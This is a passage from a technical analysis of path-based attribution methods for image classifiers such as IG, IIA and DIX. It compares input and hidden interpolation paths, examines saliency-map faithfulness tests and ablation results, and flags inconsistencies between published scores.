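For every image with non-negative pixels, $h_1$ equals $\max(0, h_3 - 1)$, so $T$ is zero and the classifier's output and input-path attributions stay the same. On the hidden path, $T$ is active from $\beta = 0.1$ to $\beta = 0.9$. It raises the attribution of $h_1$ from 0.5 to 1.3 and gives $h_3$ an attribution of $-0.8$. The total is still 1, so the completeness check does not reveal the problem.

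*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term hidden pathways for units or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output when researchers alter the activations. Liu planted such pathways in language models to test whether they could be detected (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). One test scored 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When all its units stayed within range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

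Liu also found that when one method succeeded on GPT-2, its success nearly always depended mainly on the planted pathway. That method searches for changes that produce a desired answer. Following a straight path between hidden states involves no such search, so it may activate hidden pathways less often. The number of layers above the path also matters, because a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum of units cannot act like $T$. If the ReLU is off for every state that images produce, it is also off for every weighted average of those states. A pathway of this kind can therefore switch on along a path between two real hidden states only if there are at least two layers above the path.

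Attention matrices behave differently on the two paths because of the softmax. For example, in a head without biases or normalisation, one token might have attention scores of 2 and 0 for two others, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving all the token vectors halves both queries and keys, so the scores shrink to 0.5 and 0 and the weights become 0.62 and 0.38. Halving the attention matrix instead gives weights of 0.44 and 0.06, which sum to 0.5.

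At the start of the path, tokens of zero would give equal attention weights, whereas the scaled attention matrix is all zeros. An input path changes the proportions between the weights, but the hidden path keeps them fixed. Scaling the matrix only reduces how much information the block passes between tokens, so it cannot show how the score would respond if a token attended to something else.

### Which causal question each path answers

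An input path shows how the score increases as the whole image fades in, and conductance divides that increase among the hidden units. A hidden path shows how the later layers respond when the features already computed by the network all grow in proportion. The early layers need to respond to the change if the goal is to find which parts of a photograph raised the score, but they can stay fixed if the question is how the classification head uses its features.

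Neither path gives the effect of changing one unit alone. In the example, setting either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone to zero lowers the score by 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) makes this distinction for attention heads in language models. IG recovers the exact effect of replacing one head's activation if only that head is interpolated and the rest are held fixed, but interpolating all heads together gives scores that also include interactions. Interpolating each head separately requires its own set of gradients, which takes too much compute for large models.

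Scores from joint interpolation are harder to interpret. It is hard to name a change to the image or the network whose effect they would measure, particularly when they include the activation factor.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of path, though in language models. The benchmark tests how well attribution scores identify a circuit, a small part of the model that reproduces its behaviour on a task. Both paths ran from an ordinary prompt to an altered one in five steps. Interpolating the input worked best on average. On most tasks, the two methods' errors were within 0.03 of each other, where 0 is best. But with Llama-3.1 on science questions, the error was 0.11 for the input path and 0.30 for the activation path on the easy set, and 0.22 and 0.37 on the hard set.

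On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, the activation path scored 0.81 at picking out the correct connections, compared with 0.71 for the input path. The activation path therefore did better at finding the mechanism, although the input path did slightly better at reproducing behaviour. One model with a known circuit is not enough to generalise from, and neither result is strong evidence about pixels.

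Defenders of hidden paths can reply that interpolated images are unnatural too. Hesse and colleagues found that the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply when they reduced the contrast of ImageNet photographs by multiplying them by smaller and smaller factors. An input path from a zero baseline passes through the same kind of images. In language models, even the input path leaves the set of possible inputs. No text is halfway between two words, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) blends the vectors that represent them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their all-zero baseline for text is not a valid input, but they use it because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

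The reply is right that an input path can include images unlike those the network was trained on. A circuit that reacts only to very faint images can change an IG map even if it never affects the output for a real photograph. Still, the hidden activations along an input path satisfy every relation that the early layers enforce between hidden units, so a term like $T$ can never affect the resulting attributions. Anyone can also run the classifier on the dimmed images and inspect its outputs. A hidden path lacks both advantages, but it avoids the distortions that faint images cause in the early layers.

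## What the tests of explanation maps measure

The two-pixel examples show why the paths disagree, but not which path gives better maps for a real classifier. Researchers usually try to find out by altering photographs according to their maps and running the classifier again. Barkan and colleagues used eight tests of this kind for IIA and DIX because there is no agreed measure of a good map.

### The eight tests

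Four of the tests black out pixels in an order that the map determines. In the *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan and colleagues describe how they set pixels to zero in steps of 10% and measured the area under the resulting curve:

- Positive perturbation (POS) removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records whether the classifier keeps its label. Lower is better, because losing important pixels should change the label quickly.
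- Negative perturbation (NEG) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and records the same thing. Higher is better. (The supplement says lower, but this is a slip that the main paper contradicts.)
- Deletion (DEL) removes pixels in the same order as POS but records the probability of the class. Lower is better.
- Insertion (INS) starts from a black image, reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records the probability. Higher is better.

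Revealing the top-ranked 30% of pixels on a black background gives the same picture as blacking out the other 70%. INS runs the classifier on the same pictures as NEG, and DEL on the same pictures as POS, so the four tests provide closer to two independent pieces of evidence than four. The original insertion test started from a blurred photograph, so its pictures differ from NEG's.

All four tests use only the order of the pixels. The next two also use the size of the scores, because they multiply the photograph by the map, with the map's values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $Y_i$ be the class probability for photograph $i$ and $O_i$ the probability after this masking. Over $N$ photographs, average drop percentage (ADP) and percentage of increase in confidence (PIC) are

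$$\mathrm{ADP} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{PIC} = \frac{100\%}{N}\,\#\{i : O_i > Y_i\}.$$

A good map should have a low ADP because it keeps the evidence, and a high PIC, on the theory that it also removes distracting background.

The tests behind the accuracy information curve (AIC) and softmax information curve (SIC) start from a completely blurred image and sharpen the highest-ranked areas first. They plot the classifier's performance against the information in the image, which the experimenter can estimate from the compressed file size. AIC measures performance by accuracy and SIC by the softmax output, and higher is better for both. Barkan and colleagues describe SIC's vertical axis as the entropy of the output, but then uncertain predictions would score higher. The test probably uses the class probability, as Kapishnikov and colleagues did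 for Guided IG.

### A worked curve

Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into ten equal regions: the head, three parts of the body and six pieces of background. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 whenever the head is hidden. When the head is visible, the probability is 0.9 with all three body parts visible, 0.8 with two, 0.4 with one and 0.2 with none.

A sparse map puts the head first but mixes the body with the background. Its order is head, background, body, three pieces of background, body, background, body, background. A broad map covers the whole dog but puts one body part ahead of the head, followed by the other two body parts and then the background. As we remove regions, the probability of "dog" changes as follows, with the mean standing in for the area under the curve:

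| Map and order of removal | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, highest first (DEL) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Broad, highest first (DEL) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Sparse, lowest first (INS) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
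| Broad, lowest first (INS) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

The sparse map scores slightly better than the broad one on DEL and much worse on INS. If the classifier keeps its label as long as the probability is above 0.5, POS is 0 for the sparse map and 0.11 for the broad one, and NEG is 0.33 for the sparse map and 0.78 for the broad one. The sparse map finds the most important region but ranks the rest of the image poorly, and NEG and INS depend heavily on those lower ranks. A map that ranked the head first, then the body, then the background would do at least as well as both maps on all four tests.

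This split result is possible only because the regions interact. Let $D_k$ be the photograph without its $k$ top-ranked pixels and $I_k$ the black image with only those pixels revealed. If the score were a sum of separate functions of single pixels, then

$$F(D_k) + F(I_k) = F(x) + F(x')$$

for every $k$, where $x'$ is the black image. The areas for DEL and INS would then add up to a constant, so the map that won on one test would also win on the other.

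### IG against Grad-CAM

Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared IG with Grad-CAM on ResNet101, using the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set:

| Test | Better | IG | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | Low | 17.24 | 17.82 |
| DEL | Low | 13.49 | 13.97 |
| NEG | High | 45.66 | 56.41 |
| INS | High | 39.87 | 48.14 |
| ADP | Low | 37.52 | 17.87 |
| PIC | High | 19.94 | 36.69 |
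| SIC | High | 54.67 | 76.91 |
| AIC | High | 51.92 | 74.36 |

IG scores slightly better on POS and DEL and much worse on every other metric. The same is true for the other two convolutional networks in the study, DenseNet201 and ConvNext. On the transformer ViT-B, however, IG has a worse POS than GAE, the relative of gradient rollout (22.43 versus 17.32, where lower is better).

Barkan and colleagues attribute the pattern to IG's grainy, sparse maps. They say that concentrated maps do well on POS and DEL because fewer pixels have to be removed. But each step removes a fixed 10% of the pixels whichever map is used, so the difference must come from which pixels are removed. In a 224×224 photograph, the first step removes about 5,000 pixels. For IG these are mostly separate specks, some of which probably cover details the classifier needs. For Grad-CAM they form one or two patches with a total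 area of about five cells of the 7×7 grid. Lower down IG's ranking, noise mixes the object with the background, so NEG and INS start destroying the object early. Grad-CAM keeps neighbouring pixels together, so the object stays intact for longer.

IG with a black baseline may also benefit because DEL replaces removed pixels with black. IG gives no attribution to pixels that are already black, and removing those pixels in DEL changes nothing. Another fill colour could remove this advantage.

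ADP and PIC put a sparse map at a disadvantage whether or not it is correct, because most of its values are close to zero and multiplying the image by it leaves a nearly black picture. A map of all ones contains no information, but it leaves every photograph unchanged, so $O_i = Y_i$ and ADP is 0, the best possible value. Barkan and colleagues call ADP problematic for this reason and report it only for comparison with earlier work.

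The all-ones map scores 0% on PIC, because it leaves the probability unchanged and PIC counts only increases. But changing one corner pixel of the map to zero would probably be enough to raise the score. The probability would barely move, and if it rose about as often as it fell, PIC would be near 50%, well above Grad-CAM's 36.69%. The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map of this sort that beat leading methods on existing metrics.

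A test could correct for how much of the input a map leaves visible. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for language models by normalising for the expected loss of information. Without this correction, a test may give a method a worse result merely because of how its attribution scores are distributed.

Barkan and colleagues added SIC and AIC because the Guided IG and Blur IG papers had used them, and because sparse maps might score badly on the other tests. The results did not change much, with SIC at 55.04 for Guided IG and 56.98 for Blur IG. These tests may also be biased toward certain map shapes. They come from the paper that introduced XRAI, a method that scores whole regions. Isolated sharp pixels on a blurred background show little of an object and are hard to compress, so a grainy map probably requires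 a lot of information for each gain in accuracy.

### Blacked-out images

The deletion test can leave a photograph with thousands of black specks or a black hole in place of a dog's head. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs have rarely been given such images, so a drop in the score may come from the missing evidence or from the unnatural image. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out, deletion follows a path from the photograph to a baseline image. The objection that IG's intermediate images are unnatural therefore also applies to the test.

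The shape of the map also affects how unnatural the image looks once pixels are removed. Removing scattered specks adds sharp edges throughout the image, which early filters may detect, while removing one large region adds edges only along its border. IG's small lead on POS and DEL could therefore come partly from the damage that specks do to the rest of the image. The ResNet101 figures don't distinguish this effect from a better choice of pixels.

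*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes two ways to handle the gaps left when a test removes pixels from an image. Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retrained the network on the altered images. Several attribution methods then did about as well as a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to rely on the remaining pixels. The second approach, ROAD, keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with more natural values instead of a fixed colour.

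Scores also depend on other details of the procedure, such as how many pixels are removed at a time and which class the test follows. When Barkan and colleagues explained and tested the correct class instead of the predicted one, IG's NEG on ResNet101 fell from 45.66 to 42.02. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats its scores as valid only for the procedure that produced them, because any way of altering images introduces its own bias. Procedures differ so much between papers that, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a method's score in one paper cannot be reliably compared with a rival's score in another.

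### How far the tests agree

The DIX results include ten rival methods, so we can check whether the tests rank them alike. On ResNet101, the Spearman correlation between two tests' rankings (1 if they are identical) is 0.88 for NEG and INS, 0.55 for POS and DEL, and −0.15 for INS and DEL.

Most of this conflict comes from the three methods that integrate over images: IG, Guided IG and Blur IG. Without them, the correlation between INS and DEL rises to 0.86. On DenseNet201 it rises from −0.24 to 0.86, and on ConvNext from −0.48 to 0.39. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the tests seem to agree fairly well when the maps have similar shapes. They disagree most over grainy maps versus smooth ones, which is the comparison that matters for choosing between an input path and a hidden path.

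*DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness metrics for models that read documents. Five metrics gave strongly correlated rankings. A sixth had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the others, while infidelity and monotonicity had none. Those two also failed to distinguish reliably between explanation methods, so their disagreement with the other metrics may be due more to noise than to defining faithfulness differently.

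In other cases the tests do measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One criterion checks whether the prediction depends on the features that the explanation picks out, and another checks whether those features are enough to support the prediction. If a photograph shows two dogs, either one may be enough for the label "dog", so covering one would leave the label unchanged. A map that highlights only one of the dogs would then meet the second criterion but not the first.

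Shanklin and colleagues argue that a map does not show whether the prediction depends on the highlighted part or whether that part is enough to preserve the prediction, so the test has to be chosen to suit the map's purpose. POS and DEL test dependence, while NEG, INS and ADP test whether the highlighted part is enough. By these tests on ResNet101, IG is slightly better at finding pixels whose removal changes the prediction, and Grad-CAM is much better at finding a region that preserves it.

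Neither question covers whether a map shows why the classifier chose one class over a similar one. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that a map can do well on insertion and deletion without showing this. An existing test for it relies on maps having many zero-valued pixels, so it poorly suits the dense maps that some transformer methods produce.

Researchers can also design a method around a test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks features by directly optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so a good score on those curves is mostly evidence that the optimisation worked. Much the same applies to BEE's search over baselines.

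### Randomisation checks

A map could score well by outlining the object in the photograph, without reflecting the classifier. To rule this out, Barkan and colleagues ran checks that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. They replaced the weights of VGG-19 with random ones, working down from the output through 16 layers, and compared the new maps with the originals. For both IIA3 and DIX3, the average Spearman correlation over 50,000 photographs fell sharply as they randomised more layers. It was also low when they randomised only one layer at a time.

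The other check used a network trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new photographs. Its maps had very low correlations with those of the normally trained network, so both methods passed.

Passing these checks shows that the maps depend on the weights and on what the network learned, but they could depend on them in the wrong way. If we reversed the ranking in every map, so that the least important pixel came first, the correlation between any two maps would stay the same, and the reversed method would pass every check equally well. Barkan and colleagues report the correlations only for their own methods, so the checks give no reason to prefer joint interpolation or a hidden path over IG.

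### Segmentation accuracy

Barkan and colleagues also compared maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects. For ResNet101, DIX3 correctly classified 73.17% of pixels as object or background on the 4,276 outlined ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.93% for Grad-CAM. They left IG out of this comparison and caution that better segmentation does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

A faithful map gets a poor segmentation score if the classifier relies on the background, such as the leaf under the cabbage butterfly. The tests on COCO, a collection of photographs that often contain several objects, also count every outlined object as correct, even though each map explains a single class. A map for "dog" that correctly leaves out the sofa therefore loses points. Tests with a known ground truth, where the experimenter controls which part of the image matters, avoid both problems.

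### Limits of complete and linear methods

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they expected tests to run into problems like these. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the axioms leave some basic questions unanswered. For example, a classifier might have one pixel, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. If the score is $x/2$, it rises from 0 to 1. Another score could also start at 0, rise with a slope of 1 until it reaches 1.5, and then fall with a slope of −1, so that it is also 1 at the input. Completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both cases, though brightening it slightly raises the first score and lowers the second.

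Their theorem generalises this to every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, which includes IG. (Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.) Suppose someone uses only a feature's attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour, taken for the least favourable model. Then

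$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing at random. The theorem requires that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood in question and that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

A guarantee about the worst-case model may be a poor guide to a typical one, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behaviour across models. They considered the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

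They also trained ten convolutional networks on each image dataset and sampled ten pixels from each of 20 test images. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the effect on the output. IG, plain gradients and two other local methods all performed close to random guessing, so completeness cannot fully explain the result. Changing one pixel slightly has very little effect on most classifiers, and the finding may not hold for whole regions.

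The theorem covers layer-wise IG only if the layers above the path are flexible enough, and the linear classification head of ResNet101 is not flexible enough. It does not cover DIX and IIA on convolutional networks, because their activation factor breaks completeness. This is not evidence that they predict the effect of small changes any better. The theorem also does not conflict with IG's good results on DEL, because blacking out a pixel moves it all the way to the baseline, while the theorem applies to small changes near the photograph.

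Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to learn whether a classifier needs the dog's head, one can cover the head in several ways and measure how the score changes.

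## What the ablation experiments show about each choice

An ablation experiment changes one part of a method and repeats the tests. Barkan and colleagues' ablations of IIA nearly separate the effects of path, readout layer and integrand, and their ablations of DIX provide some of the missing evidence.

Both sets of experiments covered five classifiers: ResNet101, DenseNet201, ConvNext, ViT-B and ViT-S, a smaller version of ViT-B. The ablations used only ResNet101 and ViT-B. The explanations were for the true class of each photograph in the IIA ablations and for the class the network predicted in the DIX ablations.

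On most of the eight tests, each of the 50,000 photographs contributes a value between 0 and 100, so the standard error of an average is at most 0.22 points. A one-point difference between two methods is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, though it could still come from differences in their code.

### Path against readout and integrand in ResNet101

Two variants of IIA isolate the effect of the choice of what to interpolate. IMG interpolates only the image, and ACT interpolates only the last hidden layer. Both compute attributions at the last hidden layer by multiplying the gradient by the activation. IMG follows the same path as IG but differs in its integrand and in the layer where it computes attributions. IIA2 interpolates both the image and the last layer.

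These are the scores for ResNet101, together with those for Grad-CAM, which has no path:

| Test | Better | IG | IMG | ACT | IIA2 | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | High | 42.02 | 51.33 | 53.74 | 56.22 | 56.54 |
| POS | Low | 16.93 | 19.94 | 21.76 | 16.69 | 17.65 |
| INS | High | 37.55 | 44.54 | 45.38 | 48.05 | 48.22 |
| DEL | Low | 13.46 | 15.28 | 14.36 | 12.82 | 13.63 |
| ADP | Low | 36.51 | 17.21 | 15.30 | 12.31 | 17.83 |
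| PIC | High | 21.43 | 35.12 | 39.59 | 45.21 | 37.84 |
| SIC | High | 51.54 | 72.79 | 75.37 | 78.13 | 76.87 |
| AIC | High | 52.71 | 68.87 | 71.29 | 75.88 | 72.49 |

Going from IG to IMG, which changes the readout and integrand, raises NEG by 9.31 points. Going from IMG to ACT, which moves the path from the image to the hidden layer, adds another 2.41. The first change has the larger effect on all eight tests, and on SIC its effect is about eight times as large (21.25 points against 2.58). However, IMG and ACT both do worse than IG on POS and DEL.

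ACT beats IMG on every test except POS. Grad-CAM, which needs only one gradient calculation, beats IMG on seven of the eight tests and ACT on six. IIA2, which interpolates both the image and the activations, beats Grad-CAM on six tests and is slightly worse on NEG and INS. So in this network, interpolating only one of them has little value, and the case for interpolation depends on doing both.

The arithmetic of ResNet101 makes even that gain hard to interpret. Suppose that the class score is a logit, so that its gradient $c$ at the last activation grid is constant, and that each channel's minimum is zero. Before averaging over channels, and with $z_\alpha$ for the activations of a dimmed photograph, the three maps are then

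$$m_{\text{ACT}} = \tfrac12\,c\circ z^2,\qquad m_{\text{IMG}} = \int_0^1 c\circ z_\alpha^2\,d\alpha,\qquad m_{\text{IIA2}} = \tfrac12\int_0^1 c\circ z_\alpha^2\,d\alpha .$$

ACT squares the activations of the original photograph, while IMG averages the squared activations over dimmed copies. ACT's lead could therefore just mean that activations from the full-brightness photograph locate the evidence better than an average that includes very dark copies.

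The formulas also make the IIA2 map exactly half the IMG map. Halving a map doesn't change how its pixels rank, and the tests rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which removes the factor of two. IMG and IIA2 should therefore get identical scores on all eight tests, but their published scores differ by 4.89 points on NEG and 10.09 on PIC.

One of the assumptions must therefore be false. The score may have been a softmax value, in which case the gradient varies along the hidden path and the inner integral can change the map. Many channels might also be active in every cell, which would put their minimum above zero. Or the program might do something that the formulas leave out. If the softmax explanation is right, part of IIA2's advantage over IMG would disappear when explaining the logit instead, as Miglani and colleagues did when they studied saturation.

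### How much the activation factor contributes

Going from IG to IMG changes both the readout layer and the integrand. A version that interpolates the image, reads out at the last layer and uses the plain gradient would separate their effects directly, but Barkan and colleagues don't report one. The closest substitute comes from DIX.

In the DIX paper, Barkan and colleagues tested a variant called DIX3-GRADS. Like DIX3 it averages the maps from hidden paths at the last three layers, but it integrates the plain gradient. In a convolutional network this is ordinary layer-wise IG, averaged over three layers. The results for both networks are:

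| Test | Better | ResNet101, DIX3-GRADS | ResNet101, DIX3 | ViT-B, DIX3-GRADS | ViT-B, DIX3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | High | 56.05 | 57.13 | 55.78 | 56.94 |
| POS | Low | 18.13 | 17.11 | 15.81 | 14.85 |
| INS | High | 47.88 | 48.91 | 49.33 | 50.59 |
| DEL | Low | 14.52 | 13.36 | 13.12 | 12.16 |
| ADP | Low | 17.43 | 16.02 | 36.08 | 35.58 |
| PIC | High | 37.10 | 37.29 | 27.13 | 27.41 |
| SIC | High | 76.13 | 78.12 | 68.32 | 69.11 |
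| AIC | High | 74.88 | 76.34 | 61.94 | 65.03 |

The activation factor improves the score on every test in both networks, usually by about one point. The largest gain is 3.09, on AIC for ViT-B. But the factor accounts for little of the gap between IG and the hidden-layer methods. On ResNet101 with the predicted class, for example, IG has a NEG of 45.66, while layer-wise IG with plain gradients reaches 56.05. Including the factor adds another 1.08.

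If the factor has about the same effect on an image path, most of IMG's gain over IG comes from reading out at a hidden layer. This is an assumption, since the effects of the readout layer and the integrand may not be additive. But the factor's effect would have to be several times larger on an image path to change the conclusion.

For a convolutional network, DIX3-GRADS averages maps that each satisfy completeness, meaning that each map sums to a difference in class scores (up to a constant for averaging over channels). DIX3 lacks this property but does better by about a point on most tests in the same table. Someone who wants completeness would therefore lose little by keeping the plain gradient, as DIX3-GRADS does.

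DIX3-GRADS is also about as good as Grad-CAM on ResNet101. Grad-CAM does slightly better on five tests and slightly worse on three, and the scores never differ by more than 0.8 points. The paths through three layers bring a visible benefit only with the activation factor.

### The result for ViT-B

On the transformer, the ablations of IIA give a different answer about the path. The last column shows GAE, the relative of gradient rollout that uses no path:

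| Test | Better | IG | IMG | ACT | IIA2 | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | High | 40.94 | 48.15 | 46.43 | 57.47 | 55.67 |
| POS | Low | 22.43 | 19.40 | 22.83 | 15.81 | 16.72 |
| INS | High | 35.07 | 45.86 | 41.66 | 50.49 | 49.65 |
| DEL | Low | 17.90 | 16.31 | 18.19 | 13.12 | 13.99 |
| ADP | Low | 41.35 | 34.39 | 39.62 | 31.08 | 36.09 |
| PIC | High | 16.89 | 25.78 | 22.90 | 28.97 | 25.53 |
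| SIC | High | 58.91 | 68.83 | 69.16 | 70.34 | 68.26 |
| AIC | High | 54.93 | 62.86 | 63.51 | 63.93 | 60.67 |

On ViT-B, interpolating the input image (IMG) beats interpolating the activations (ACT) on six of the eight tests. ACT leads only on SIC and AIC, by 0.33 and 0.65 points. Barkan and colleagues write that ACT outperforms IMG and take this as a sign that interpolating the activations is necessary, but ACT outperforms IMG only on ResNet101.

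On six tests, changing the readout and integrand still matters more than moving the path to the hidden layer. On POS and DEL, moving the path loses slightly more than the other changes gained, so ACT performs slightly worse than IG.

A hidden path plausibly does badly here because it gives gradient rollout less varied gradients to combine. ACT scales the attention matrix in the vision transformer's last block, where only the class token's row affects the class score, and leaves every earlier block unchanged. An image path changes the attention in all the blocks. The input path also did better on average in Mueller and colleagues' tests on language models, although their task was to find circuits.

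On NEG, interpolating only the image scores 7.52 points below GAE, interpolating only the last layer (ACT) scores 9.24 points below it, and interpolating both scores 1.80 points above it. Barkan and colleagues call the two contributions complementary, but it's odd that two changes that each lower the score so much would raise it together. Averaging ACT's calculation over dimmed copies of the image might cancel some noise, but 11.04 points is a large gain for that to explain.

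### Conflicting scores for the same method

DIX1, which uses only the last layer, makes it possible to check ACT. Both methods have the same hidden path, baselines, integrand and number of steps. For a convolutional network their published formulas are identical, and for a transformer both use gradient rollout. The scores, however, do not match:

| Test | Better | ResNet101, ACT | ResNet101, DIX1 | ViT-B, ACT | ViT-B, DIX1 |
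|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | High | 53.74 | 55.47 | 46.43 | 55.98 |
| POS | Low | 21.76 | 17.47 | 22.83 | 15.49 |
| INS | High | 45.38 | 47.53 | 41.66 | 49.38 |
| DEL | Low | 14.36 | 13.72 | 18.19 | 13.06 |
| ADP | Low | 15.30 | 17.21 | 39.62 | 36.96 |
| PIC | High | 39.59 | 36.54 | 22.90 | 26.94 |
| SIC | High | 75.37 | 76.85 | 69.16 | 67.79 |
| AIC | High | 71.29 | 75.48 | 63.51 | 61.56 |

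The ACT figures are for the true class and the DIX1 figures are for the predicted class, but this can't account for the gap. The IIA paper gives scores for both classes. For four methods on ViT-B, switching between the classes changes NEG by at most 1.46 points, compared with the 9.55-point gap between ACT and DIX1. For twelve methods on ResNet101, it changes POS by at most 0.41 points, compared with a gap of 4.29.

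The two papers also seem to use the same tests, since they report almost identical figures for the competing methods. One small exception is an INS score of 47.85 in one paper and 47.05 in the other.

The difference most likely comes from how the two programs compute the maps. For transformers, they might apply gradient rollout to different sets of blocks. The DIX formula uses only the chosen layer's attention and gradients in the rollout, while the IIA formula allows those of all layers up to that one. A difference in rollout cannot explain the gap on ResNet101, because neither method uses rollout there.

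The measured benefit of joint interpolation depends on which of the two sets of figures is used. Adding an image path to the hidden path raises NEG on ViT-B by 11.04 points compared with ACT. Compared with DIX1, with the predicted class used for both methods, it raises NEG only from 55.98 to 56.01, while INS falls slightly from 49.38 to 49.31 and PIC falls from 26.94 to 26.18. Only ADP still improves by a sizeable amount, from 36.96 to 33.93.

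In the same comparison with DIX1 on ResNet101, NEG, POS, INS, DEL and AIC improve by less than a point, and SIC improves by 1.67. ADP and PIC improve by 4.42 and 6.42, but these two tests depend heavily on how much of the photograph a map leaves visible.

The comparison between an image path and a hidden path on ViT-B also changes. IMG beats ACT on six tests, but DIX1 beats IMG on five, although the classes differ.

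DIX1 fits the other results better. On ResNet101 it wins four tests against Grad-CAM and loses four, never by more than 1.12 points, which is about what we would expect if the gradient were constant. On ViT-B it beats GAE on seven tests, so a hidden path does not by itself lower scores, and IIA2's good scores need no special explanation. These results suggest, though only indirectly, that something went wrong with ACT and perhaps with IMG too. Running both programs on the same photographs would settle whether it did.

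The IG scores for ViT-B have a smaller problem. All eight are identical in the two papers, although the IIA paper labels them as scores for the true class and the DIX paper labels them as scores for the predicted class. The papers' IG scores for ResNet101 differ, as expected. One of the ViT-B labels is presumably wrong, but readers can't check this in either paper's main table of transformer results because neither table includes IG. On ResNet101, the choice of class changes IG's NEG by 3.64 points. An error of that size on ViT-B would change the 7.21-point gain from IG to IMG but not eliminate it.

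### Map resolution

Another variant, IIA2 (L-1), interpolates the image and the penultimate layer. In ResNet101 this makes the map finer (14×14 instead of 7×7), but in ViT-B the resolution stays the same.

| Test | Better | ResNet101, IIA2 (L-1) | ResNet101, IIA2 | ViT-B, IIA2 (L-1) | ViT-B, IIA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | High | 52.07 | 56.22 | 56.52 | 57.47 |
| POS | Low | 12.61 | 16.69 | 17.78 | 15.81 |
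| INS | High | 46.82 | 48.05 | 50.24 | 50.49 |
| DEL | Low | 10.32 | 12.82 | 14.76 | 13.12 |
| ADP | Low | 38.46 | 12.31 | 38.19 | 31.08 |
| PIC | High | 21.08 | 45.21 | 25.64 | 28.97 |
| SIC | High | 72.26 | 78.13 | 69.22 | 70.34 |
| AIC | High | 67.28 | 75.88 | 63.42 | 63.93 |

On ResNet101, the finer grid gives the best POS and DEL scores in the ablation, ahead of IIA3. On the other six tests it does worse than the coarse grid, and its ADP and PIC scores are slightly worse than IG's. On ViT-B, the last layer gives the best scores on all eight tests.

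Barkan and colleagues attribute the split on ResNet101 to resolution, because a finer grid gives more concentrated maps. Resolution is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because IG has the finest map possible and still has a worse POS (16.93) than the penultimate layer's 14×14 grid (12.61).

They also conclude that, in both networks, the last layer combines features better than the penultimate one at equal resolution. Only the ViT-B results support this, because the ResNet101 layers were not compared at equal resolution. Averaging the 14×14 map over blocks of four cells and repeating the tests would allow that comparison.

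The ablations do not include a similar control for the main result, IMG's gain over IG. That gain includes the effect of replacing a grainy map with a smooth one, and several of the tests reward smooth maps. Averaging the IG map over 32×32-pixel squares would give it the same resolution as IMG. If its scores then rose most of the way to IMG's, most of the gain would come from smoothing rather than from reading out at a hidden layer.

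A variant of DIX shows how strongly the shape of a map can affect a score. DIX2 averages the maps from the last two layers, while DIX2-MUL multiplies them, which leaves high values only where both maps have them. Both methods use the same paths, layers and integrand. On ResNet101, multiplying instead of averaging lowers PIC from 40.21 to 28.46 and worsens ADP from 15.68 to 21.38, but changes NEG by only about a point. The change in PIC is more than twice the effect of moving the path from IMG to ACT.

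### Joint paths against separate hidden paths

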